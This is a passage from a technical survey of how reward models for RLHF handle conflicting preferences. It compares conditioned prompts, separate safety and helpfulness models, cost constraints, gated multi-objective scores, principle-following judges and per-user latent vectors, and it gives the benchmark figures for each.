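A conditioned reward model could do more for people who disagree about the same query. In the grant example, suppose the reward model received each student's income group as context and learned the students' values exactly. Averaging its scores over the two groups would then give the true average, which favours mentioning the grant. The pooled labels did not favour mentioning it. The reward model would not need to learn the poorer students' value of 10 precisely, since the average would favour mentioning the grant for any value above 4.

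That calculation works only if the students' choices are somewhat random, and about equally so in both groups. It also requires a record of each annotator's group. InternLM2 gives each query one domain's prompt rather than averaging over contexts in this way, and the policy learns to satisfy that domain's standard.

### Accuracy with and without the prompts

Cai and colleagues tested the system prompts by training 7-billion-parameter reward models on the same data mixture with and without the prompts. The figures are the percentages of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

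| Test data | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF helpfulness, base set | 73.3 | 75.1 | 1.8 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness, online set | 64.5 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 72.5 | 73.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.3 | 75.4 | 7.1 |
| Stanford Reddit replies | 69.2 | 75.8 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics (PRM800k) | 72.1 | 77.2 | 5.1 |

Accuracy rose on every dataset, but the gains were smallest on helpfulness and harmlessness, the conflict that Cai and colleagues use to motivate the method. The 0.7-point gain on harmlessness could easily be due to chance. The prompts may add little on HH-RLHF because a reward model can usually distinguish a hostile conversation from an ordinary one without them.

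The larger gains elsewhere are harder to explain. Summaries and Reddit replies might conflict because both datasets start from Reddit posts, and a good summary of a post is very different from a good reply to it. That would not explain the gain in mathematics. The system prompts may also help the model distinguish the labelling habits of different datasets, which would improve its label predictions without resolving a disagreement about what people want.

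The public benchmark scores provide no further evidence about conditioning, because they measure how well the models work without the conditional system prompts. InternLM released the reward models in July 2024 and reported scores of 80.6, 86.6 and 89.5 for the three sizes on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. According to a note beneath the results, the team left out the conditional system prompts "for a fair comparison". The sample code on the model card also scores conversations without a system prompt, so people who follow it will use the models the same way.

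### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

Cai and colleagues presented their design as an alternative to Meta's method for Llama 2, an open model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and added others from public datasets.

The safety and helpfulness models were specialists, but each also trained on some of the other's comparisons. The safety model's data included 10% helpfulness comparisons, which improved its accuracy, especially when both answers were safe.

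| Test data | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Each model did better on its own criterion, but the helpfulness model had the larger advantage. It came within 1.7 points of the safety model on Meta's safety test, while the safety model did only a little better than chance on helpfulness. The safety model's lead was wider on pairs where annotators considered one answer significantly safer, with 94.3% accuracy against the helpfulness model's 89.9%. These results show that the models learned different things, but not how much worse a single model trained on a balanced mixture would have been.

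During PPO, Meta used the safety score as the reward if engineers had tagged the prompt as one that might lead to an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

This rule depends on the answer as well as the query, so if an ordinary question produces a dangerous answer, a low safety score can still override the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. The other 45% would receive the helpfulness score if their prompts were untagged.

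OpenAI later used a smoother combination for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score helpfulness h and safety s from 0 to 1 and multiply them:

reward = h × s.

An unsafe answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe but bare refusal with h = 0.1 earns 0.1, while a refusal that also offers useful, safe alternatives might have h = 0.6 and earn 0.6. Under Meta's rule, the two refusals could earn the same reward on a tagged prompt, because only safety counts there. Multiplication therefore addresses the excessive caution that Bai and colleagues found in early policies.

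The safety score also uses context. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and OpenAI has a written policy for each category. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the new method made answers safer on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, while safety on plainly benign and malicious requests stayed about the same.

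### A limit on average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) also trained two models, but they changed the labels and the training objective too. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply can rank higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, and both judgements remain in the data.

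Asking about helpfulness and safety separately reduced disagreement modestly. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of safety labels, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Separate questions avoid the conflict in pooled data that comes from people weighing the two criteria differently, but most of the disagreement remained within each criterion.

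The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model, whose score rises with harm. An extra term in the cost model's loss uses the safe and unsafe labels to push the costs of safe answers below zero and those of unsafe answers above it. The sign of a cost therefore classifies a single answer as safe or unsafe, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry score is only meaningful relative to other scores.

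PPO then tries to maximise the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0.

A larger d makes the limit stricter. The algorithm combines the reward and the limit into a single objective by subtracting λ times the cost term from the reward, and it adjusts λ during training. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harmful answers are penalized more heavily. Once the policy meets the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

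Dai and colleagues compared this adaptive method with seven fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but the adaptive method did better on both criteria, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. That decline cannot be credited to the cost limit alone, because the team also collected new labels each round and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses.

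The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can compensate for a harmful one. With d = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which is within the limit. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be safe but adopted the average because the stricter condition was difficult to train with. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

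### A gate that weighs 19 scores

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which trains one network to give 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness, safety, verbosity and code readability. A much smaller network, called a gate, uses the prompt to choose a weight for each score. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum.

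Invented numbers for two of the scores show how the gate works. Suppose a robbery plan scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the gate weights safety at 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2 for this prompt, the plan gets 0.26 and the refusal gets 0.76. If it weighted safety at 0.1 and helpfulness at 0.9, the same scores would give the plan 0.82 and the refusal 0.27.

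Most of the 19 scores rose with length, and non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that all the scores share. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. They used the same multiples for every prompt, including prompts that call for a long answer.

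ArmoRM took little compute to train because it reused an existing Llama-3 reward model with 8 billion parameters and left its main network unchanged. Fitting the 19 scores took only linear regression on a CPU, and training the gate took one GPU. The data requirements were heavier, with numerical ratings from eight datasets for the scores and preference pairs from ten datasets for the gate. Each rated example could lack most of the 19 ratings.

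ArmoRM averaged 90.8 on RewardBench's four main categories, compared with 84.7 for the ordinary Llama-3 reward model it started from. Wang and colleagues did not report a version with fixed weights, so the gain could come from the ratings, the additional pairs or the gate. *Pragma-VL* (2026) offers somewhat more direct evidence from models that handle images as well as text. Its reward model, which weights separate helpfulness and safety scores according to the query, predicted preferences better than a model with one score.

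High RewardBench scores from 2024 also deserve some caution. Leading models on that benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), which has mostly new prompts and four answers to choose from. The same study found that a reward model can perform much worse in RLHF if it comes from a different model family than the policy. InternLM2's reward model and policy avoided that mismatch because both started from the same chat model.

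Like InternLM2's method, ArmoRM selects a standard from the query alone, so it applies the same weights when two users send the same prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, treats ArmoRM's gate as dependent on the prompt and warns against describing its effect with a single fixed set of weights.

### Cost, data and control

| Method | Reward networks | Labels | What sets the balance |
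|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | One | Preference pairs sorted by domain | The system prompt chosen for each query, and the labels within that domain |
| Llama 2 | Two | Pairs judged for helpfulness or safety | Tagged prompts and a safety threshold |
| Safe RLHF | Two | Two rankings per pair and a safety label per answer | A limit on average cost |
| ArmoRM | One, with a small gate | Ratings on 19 scales and preference pairs | Weights that the gate learns from pooled pairs |

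Cai and colleagues argue that using several reward models makes training slower and more expensive. In their set-up, a second reward model would increase the number of full-sized networks in PPO from four to five. The extra model would take up memory, but it would only score finished answers, without generating text or updating its weights.

The designs that need less compute give developers less direct control over the balance between helpfulness and safety. With Safe RLHF, a team that wants a more cautious assistant can change d and repeat PPO without collecting new labels. Meta could change the threshold or tag more prompts. InternLM2 has no equivalent setting within a domain, so its developers would have to change the labels, or send some queries to a different system prompt and accept its other effects.

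ArmoRM's developers can inspect the 19 scores and could set the weights by hand, but the standard gate learns those weights from the pairs in its training data. About a third of those pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The balance between criteria, which no human annotator or developer chose directly, therefore partly reflects GPT-4's judgements and the sizes of the available datasets.

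## Do reward models use the context they are given?

A context is useful only if it changes the scores. InternLM2's system prompts made little difference on helpfulness and harmlessness, where a reward model could often infer the criterion from the conversation. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues built a stricter test from pairs on which only the context determines the better answer. They also derived a bound that separates errors in judging answers within a context from errors in judging which context applies.

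### A bound on the error

Take one prompt and two answers. Let Δ_z be the true difference in value between the answers in context z, and let p_z be the probability that z applies to someone who sends this prompt. The overall difference is the average over contexts:

Δ = Σ p_z Δ_z.

This is the average value needed in the college-grant example, not the Borda count that pooled labels tend to produce. A reward model's own estimates are written Δ̂_z and p̂_z. An ordinary reward model never computes the weights p̂_z, so the analysis assumes that its score can be broken down in the same way.

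Adding and subtracting Σ p_z Δ̂_z splits the error into two sums:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p_z (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p_z − p̂_z).

Since the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values,

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p_z |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p_z − p̂_z|.

The sum containing |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| measures misjudgement within contexts. The other sum measures misjudgement about which context applies, which has a larger effect when the model strongly prefers one of the answers.

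Suppose 70% of the people who ask a certain medical question are patients and 30% are doctors. A plain-language answer is worth 2 more than a technical one to the patients and 2 less to the doctors. A reward model assumes an even split and estimates the differences as 1.5 and −1. The true overall difference is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, while the model's estimate is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so the error is 0.55. The bound is

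(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) + (1.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.65 + 0.50 = 1.15.

The bound is about twice the error because the model's two misjudgements within contexts almost cancel. Nearly all the error comes from the wrong weights. Correcting the weights alone would reduce the error to 0.05, while correcting the judgements alone would raise it to 0.8. The bound guarantees a small error when both parts are small, but a developer cannot tell from it which part to fix first.

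If a user states their profession and the reward model receives it, that profession has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0, so the only remaining error is misjudgement within that context. Pitis and colleagues therefore suggest that annotators' time may be better spent recording contexts than ranking answers to ambiguous prompts.

A more specific context makes answers easier to judge but is harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context specifies the preferred answer, so judging is trivial but inferring the context is as hard as finding the best answer.

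### Pairs that reverse

Some earlier datasets attached a criterion to each comparison, but the criterion rarely changed the result. On one of them, Preference Bench, a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral ranked 89.4% of pairs correctly without the criteria and 91.5% with them. A model could therefore do well on that dataset by preferring generally good answers.

Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write pairs without that shortcut. Given a prompt with no single correct answer, it wrote two criteria and two answers, with each answer better under a different criterion. It then filtered its own proposals and wrote a scenario to imply each criterion without stating it. Of about 42,000 prompts, 10,167 ended up in the training set and 1,000 in the test set. The better answer in each pair changes with the context, so a model that ignores context gets about half the pairs right.

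One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer discusses vitamin C and the pizza's invention in Canada in the 1960s, and the second discusses sales and supply chains. The criterion "Considers the economic impact of pineapple on pizza on the food industry" favours the second answer, while a criterion about nutritional and historical facts favours the first. In the scenario version, a student needs the essay for either a nutrition class or a business competition.

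The researchers judged 100 pairs of each type without seeing the labels and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. They had designed the pairs to be easy to judge given the context. In the pizza example, matching the topic of the criterion to the topic of the answers is enough to choose between them, even though each answer is one paragraph instead of the five requested.

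The team fine-tuned the Mistral reward model on about 20,000 of these examples and 13,000 ordinary comparisons with generic contexts such as "Overall quality". They repeated the experiment with a smaller model based on Google's Gemma. The table shows the proportion of test pairs each model ranked correctly when given the context.

| Model | Stated criteria | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.761 | 0.655 |
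| Gemma 2B, trained on reversals | 0.968 | 0.909 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.867 | 0.749 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on reversals | 0.985 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 0.925 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.901 | 0.748 |

Existing models made considerable use of stated criteria but had more trouble with scenarios, where they had to work out what the user needed. Training on reversals narrowed that gap and raised accuracy on scenarios above 0.9, even in a model with 2 billion parameters. A lack of suitable training examples seems to have limited small reward models in 2024 more than their size did.

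The test favours the trained models, because the same GPT-4 procedure produced both the test and their training data. A better check is Multifaceted Bench, which another team created by writing different system prompts for the same request. The Mistral model improved from 0.679 to 0.787 on that benchmark, still far from a perfect score. The comparison also puts GPT-4 Turbo at a disadvantage, because it rated each answer separately on a whole-number scale and the researchers broke ties at random, while the other models gave finer scores.

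### Nonsense and reversed criteria

A model can do well on reasonable criteria and still fall back on its usual preferences when a criterion is strange. To test this, Pitis and colleagues added two unusual instructions to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers. One instruction asked for nonsensical answers and random ratings, so the model's agreement with the original human choices should have fallen to about 0.5. The other asked for bad examples and told the judge to rate poor answers higher, so agreement should have fallen well below 0.5.

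| Model | No added criterion | Nonsense | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on reversals | 0.772 | 0.535 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0.727 | 0.543 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 0.778 | 0.452 | 0.352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.720 | 0.498 | 0.393 |

A judge that completely reversed its preferences would score 1 minus its ordinary agreement, or about 0.23 for the trained Mistral model. That model scored 0.518, so the instruction weakened its usual preferences without reversing them. The instruction hardly affected UltraRM, an ordinary reward model. The trained model came closer to a full reversal on Preference Bench, where its score fell from 0.913 to 0.293. Llama 3 Instruct 8B's score barely changed on that benchmark, from 0.883 to 0.865.

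The reversed criterion is a better test than the nonsense instruction, which asks for both nonsensical answers and random ratings. A judge that follows the request for nonsense should prefer the worse answer instead of choosing at random. A judge that rates both answers equally would also score about 0.5 after random tie-breaking, whether or not it had interpreted the instruction correctly.

Small judges still had this problem in 2026. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used Mistral-7B to reverse the clinician-written criteria for medical conversations in the HealthBench benchmark. Each reversal should have switched the verdict of the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, between pass and fail, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama. When Mistral-7B reversed the answer instead and the criterion stayed the same, the verdict changed in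 just 37.7% of cases, so the judge had trouble with more than context. Some of the reversed texts may not have been true opposites, despite a manual check.

The numbers on a rating scale can affect a judge's ratings even when each level has a written description. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales but kept the descriptions, so the description that used to go with 5 might now go with 1. It then converted the new ratings back to the original scale, compared them with the judge's earlier ratings, and subtracted the inconsistency that appears when a judge repeats the same task. Agreement did not exceed the level expected from repetition in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it was generally lower.

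### Context for real human choices

The Chatbot Arena data does not include users' reasons for preferring one answer to another, so Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply criteria for 1,000 comparisons. For each comparison, GPT-4 read the prompt and both answers, decided which answer was better, and wrote a criterion meant to lead another judge to the same choice.

These criteria raised the accuracy of the reward model trained on reversals only from 0.772 to 0.781, or nine more correct pairs. The original Mistral model's accuracy rose from 0.776 to 0.793. Training on reversals therefore brought no advantage here, probably because the main difficulty was guessing what the user wanted. When GPT-4 guessed wrong, a model that followed GPT-4's criterion more faithfully would make the same mistake.

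In another version, GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had preferred and wrote the criterion that the user had probably applied. The trained model's accuracy rose to 0.909, but this is not a fair estimate of the benefit of context, because the criterion can reveal the label. Suppose only the preferred answer included a worked example. GPT-4 could write "explains the method with a worked example", which would identify that answer even if the user had chosen it for some other reason. A deployed reward model can't get this help because it scores new answers before anyone has chosen between them.

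The figure is still useful for comparing reward models. With the same label-informed criteria, the original Mistral model reached 0.859, five points less than the model trained on reversals. This training improved the use of informative criteria for real questions, but the criteria still had to be supplied separately.

The team also wrote a context for each subset of two other benchmarks. With these contexts, the trained model's accuracy rose from 0.887 to 0.919 on HHH, a set of 222 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 0.838 to 0.871 on RewardBench. Some of the contexts also revealed part of the answer. The hard part of handling borderline requests was deciding whether to refuse, but for those that a model should refuse, the context already called for a refusal.

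### Finding the relevant part of a profile

A user's profile is harder to apply than a single criterion because most of it is irrelevant to any particular question. This was the main difficulty in *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which built profiles from the World Values Survey and added preferences about style, such as concise or warm writing. Each full profile had about 200 statements of values and four of style. Two trained reward models and four general language models then served as judges, choosing between answers that differed in values, style or both.

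The best judge's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with a full one. With only the relevant statements, the best judges exceeded 99%, partly because the team had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly under the same condition. Even so, judges applied a preference much more reliably when they didn't have to find it in the full profile. They would have the same difficulty with a profile that a language model inferred from past choices, and that profile might also contain mistakes.

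Profiles can also change scores in ways largely unrelated to what users want. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gave three reward models the same answers to 127 questions, paired with different descriptions of the user's psychological state. The descriptions accounted for 7–30% of the variation in scores. ArmoRM, the model with 19 separate scores, rated answers higher with a description than without one, while the other two rated them lower.

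The study treats any change in score as a fault, on the principle that an answer's quality should not depend on who the user is. That principle is too strict, since a doctor and a patient may need different answers. The score changes in opposite directions suggest that the models had not learned a common rule about distressed users, but these changes may matter less than they appear to. Only the differences between answers' scores for the same user affect the ranking, so a user description that lowers every score by 2 leaves it unchanged. Comparing one answer's scores across users therefore does not show whether the models would choose a different answer for each user.

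### RewardAnything and unseen principles

In *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the context is a written principle, which can be as short as a request for concise answers or as long as a list of rules. The judge is built on Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba. It reads the principle, the user's prompt and a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. One run can therefore evaluate ten answers, while comparing every pair would take 45 runs.

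The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training. Four language models judged how well each answer followed its principle, and a consensus procedure combined their rankings. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several evaluations of the same list of answers and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Agreement with the consensus made up 85% of the reward, and correct formatting made up the other 15%. Swapping an answer rated 5 with one rated 2 lowered the reward more than swapping answers rated 2 and 1.

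The other 50 principles went into a test called RABench. Ten language models answered prompts from RewardBench while trying to follow one of these principles. The team kept the longest ranking in which at least three of the four judges supported the order of every pair. Two people then checked each ranking, and the team discarded any that either rejected. The final test has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

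| Judge | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything without principles | 67.4% |

RewardAnything almost matched GPT-4.1, a much more expensive judge, on principles it had not seen in training. A version trained and tested without principles still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, so many pairs did not require the principle. This is plausible because a stronger language model would often write a better answer and also follow the principle more closely. The principles raised accuracy by about 14 points, which is a better measure of their effect than the full model's margin over chance.

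The results also measure agreement with a particular group of language models. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped create the reference rankings, and RewardAnything was trained on labels made in a similar way. Human reviewers removed bad rankings, but the remaining ones still came from the language models. The test principles were new, but they came from the same pool of 200 as the training principles. RABench is therefore good evidence that RewardAnything can handle new principles similar to those it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it can handle principles from other sources.

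Accuracy depended heavily on the training method. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate the consensus evaluations instead of using GRPO, accuracy was only 62.3%, below that of the untrained Qwen3-8B. They attribute this to memorisation. The GRPO model reached 73.9% without written reasoning before its scores.

RABench changes the prompts and the principles together, so it cannot show which change is harder for models. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) separates the two in essay marking. In every version of its task, the model must apply a rubric that was absent from its training labels, and only the hardest version also uses new essays.

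### Principles drawn from human comments

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA took the principles in *RLBFF* from human feedback. They started with 40,821 examples in which people had explained in a few sentences what was good or bad about an answer. DeepSeek-V3 turned the explanations into principles with yes-or-no verdicts and quoted the supporting text. For example, a comment about missing notes in a program became "includes inline comments: no". The team kept a principle only if every other annotator of the answer had made a similar point, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging those that repeated the same point left 33,000, with 1,414 different wordings. More than half of the wordings were a single word, such as "clarity".

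The reward model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives a prompt, an answer and a principle. Its score is

log P(Yes) − log P(No),

where P(Yes) is the model's probability that the answer satisfies the principle. It needs to generate only one token, while RewardAnything writes out its reasoning first.

The team tested this model on PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs in which one answer satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. Three people labelled each answer, and the benchmark includes only labels on which all three agreed. The model scored 91.6%, compared with 73.5% for RewardAnything and 67.2% for R3, another model that judges answers by written rubrics.

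An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which did not receive the principles, scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs from the new model. PrincipleBench tests for faults such as repetition, errors and missing information, which make an answer worse under almost any criterion. An ordinary reward model can therefore identify the better answer without knowing which fault the principle mentions. The benchmark shows that the model recognises common faults, but gives little evidence of whether it uses the principles. RewardAnything also faced a stricter scoring rule, because a judge that compares answers had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders.

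A different experiment gives better evidence that the principle affects the new model. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with one correct answer each, the researchers normally chose a principle to suit each category. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.9%. The drop is fairly small for a benchmark with a few hundred pairs. The full score also depended on someone choosing suitable principles.

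Wang and colleagues also report two problems with RewardAnything. Its reported average of 86.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer correctness to style, was calculated with a different formula from other models' results. The corrected average was 83.1%. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first but only 65.1% when it came second, so giving it a principle did not remove its preference for the first answer.

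### Clashing principles

A principle that lists several goals must also explain how to weigh them, or the original problem returns. Yu and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench pairs in which a correct but short answer competes with a wrong but detailed one. RewardAnything chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when the principle considered only accuracy, and 81.6% when it considered length only between equally correct answers. It did so notably less often when the principle weighted length and correctness equally. Simply listing accuracy and detail as goals could be worse than a vague request for good responses, while adding rules for resolving conflicts helped most.

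The advice to state priorities is sensible, but the lower scores do not always mean the model failed to follow the principle. RM-Bench counts only the correct answer as right. If the principle values length and correctness equally, a short correct answer and a long wrong one each satisfy one goal, so the principle does not determine which is better.

When preferences conflict and the context doesn't rank them, judges usually still favour one. Ghate and colleagues gave six judges profiles that contained both values and style preferences, without saying which mattered more. When the two conflicted, all six favoured style, by an average margin of about 33 percentage points. Judges still favoured style in a follow-up test with four statements of each kind, so the larger number of value statements in the full profile was not the cause.

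Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested whether judges can detect when a rubric does not determine which answer is better. In one example, someone asks how to get to a campus. One answer gives two options and mentions cost, while the other is shorter and recommends a single option. Each satisfies two of four criteria. One reasonable set of weights gives the first answer 0.70 and the second 0.30, and another gives the opposite result. A judge that picks a winner here adds a preference that the rubric does not contain.

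TradeoffBench gives judges an explicit rule for comparing two answers on five criteria. An answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer has an advantage, the judge must report that the rubric does not determine a winner, and may not choose the answer that wins on more criteria. One version of the benchmark states the result on every criterion, so that judges don't have to work it out from the answers.

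Six open models without step-by-step reasoning correctly judged every pair that had a clear winner or a complete tie. But on 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the models chose the same answer both times in 577 cases. All 577 choices favoured the answer that won on more criteria, although the rule prohibited deciding by counting criteria.

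With reasoning switched on, three models made this mistake in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. One of them, Qwen3-8B, had named a winner in about a quarter of the conflicts without reasoning. Reasoning can therefore fix a judge's failure to follow an explicit rule about conflicts when it has each answer's results on each criterion.

The problem returned when judges had to read the answers themselves. When given no rule for trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol, a newer reasoning model, chose a winner without stating its assumption about priorities in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Judges were also given the explicit rule for real answers from MultiPref where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open model did so in 25 of 29. These samples are small. Reasoning about the rule cannot help if the judge scores the answers differently from the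 human raters.

People disagree about those scores too. When Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to a MultiPref rater's own scores on each criterion, the answer it picked contradicted that rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other raters' scores instead, the figure was 28.8%. Using a single other rater's scores produced a similar gap, so averaging was not the cause. A reward model that applies a written criterion perfectly can therefore still make the wrong choice for a particular person, because two people who agree that clarity matters may disagree about which answer is clearer.

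## What can be done when the context was never recorded?

Most preference datasets do not record which criterion an annotator applied or what situation they imagined. Researchers may be able to infer this from the annotator's other choices, since someone who usually picks the shorter answer will probably do so again. They use these past judgements in three main ways. They ask a language model to write a profile from them, compress them into a list of numbers, or put them directly into the reward model's input. All three methods require a record of which judgements came from the same person or group, but not anyone's identity.

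### A profile written from past choices

Pitis and colleagues tested written profiles with five invented users. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the team's preference-reversal data as each user would, then wrote a new profile from 2 to 32 of that user's choices. The team's reward model trained on reversals used the new profile to predict the user's choices on the test pairs.

| User | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
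|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.764 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.672 |
| Average of all five | 0.528 | 0.637 | 0.696 | 0.762 | 0.803 |

On average, two choices closed 40% of the gap between having no profile and having the true one, and 32 choices closed 85%. The largest gains were for users whose tastes ran against the reward model's defaults, such as user 3, about whom the model was right less than a third of the time without a profile. User 5 was harder to describe. The gap for this user was smaller, and 32 choices closed only about half of it.

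Inferring profiles for real people would probably require more choices. GPT-4 Turbo both labelled the data and inferred the profiles, so it may have recognised its own way of applying a profile. It was probably also more consistent than people are when they repeat judgements. A practical advantage of a written profile is that the user can read and correct it.

### A hidden vector for each person

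Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the written profile with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns for itself. In variational preference learning (VPL), a network called the encoder reads several comparisons by one person. It outputs a normal distribution over possible vectors z, which is wide if the choices leave the person's taste uncertain. The reward model then takes a vector from this distribution as an extra input. The two networks train together to maximise

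average log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − β × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ standard normal).

The KL term discourages the encoder from storing details that don't help predict choices. The width of the distribution can also guide which questions to ask a new user. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance.

Reward scales can differ greatly between people. If someone's choices are perfectly predictable, training can keep widening the gaps between their rewards for different answers, and that person's rewards would then dominate a policy trained for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to other answers. This is a Borda count for one person, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

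Their main language test used UltraFeedback's separate GPT-4 ratings for different qualities. One simulated user always preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one, and the team removed pairs on which the two users agreed. A VPL model based on Llama-2-7B predicted 76.4% of choices correctly, compared with 47.2% for an ordinary reward model. With four kinds of user and a smaller model, GPT-2, VPL predicted 61.5% correctly and the ordinary model 53.5%. Since the two users in the first test never agreed, a single known choice would in principle identify the user, so much of the remaining error must come from how hard it is to tell helpfulness from honesty in the text.

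### When every person gets the same vector

The KL penalty falls to zero if the encoder ignores the choices and outputs the standard normal distribution for every user. This is an easy solution when the reward model can already predict many labels from the prompt and answer alone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL often did this, which turned it back into an ordinary reward model. In tests with four kinds of user, two Llama 3 models and three penalty strengths, no dimension of the vector ever varied noticeably between users. With the larger model, VPL's accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary reward model.

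Their remedy gives each user an imaginary opposite, made by exchanging the chosen and rejected answers in every example. An extra loss pushes the two users' mean vectors in opposite directions:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_opposite)).

This loss is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions, so it penalizes an encoder that gives everyone the same vector. A second part of the loss keeps the widths of the two distributions similar, because reversing someone's choices does not change how much evidence they provide. The full method also transforms the vector into a more flexible distribution and adjusts its influence for each user.

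On the four-user test, 96% of the vector's dimensions now varied between users, and accuracy rose to 62.2%. But variation alone does not make a vector useful. In the two-user version, 91% of VPL's dimensions varied, yet its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for an ordinary model. The swap-guided method reached only 63.7%.

### A few shared reward functions

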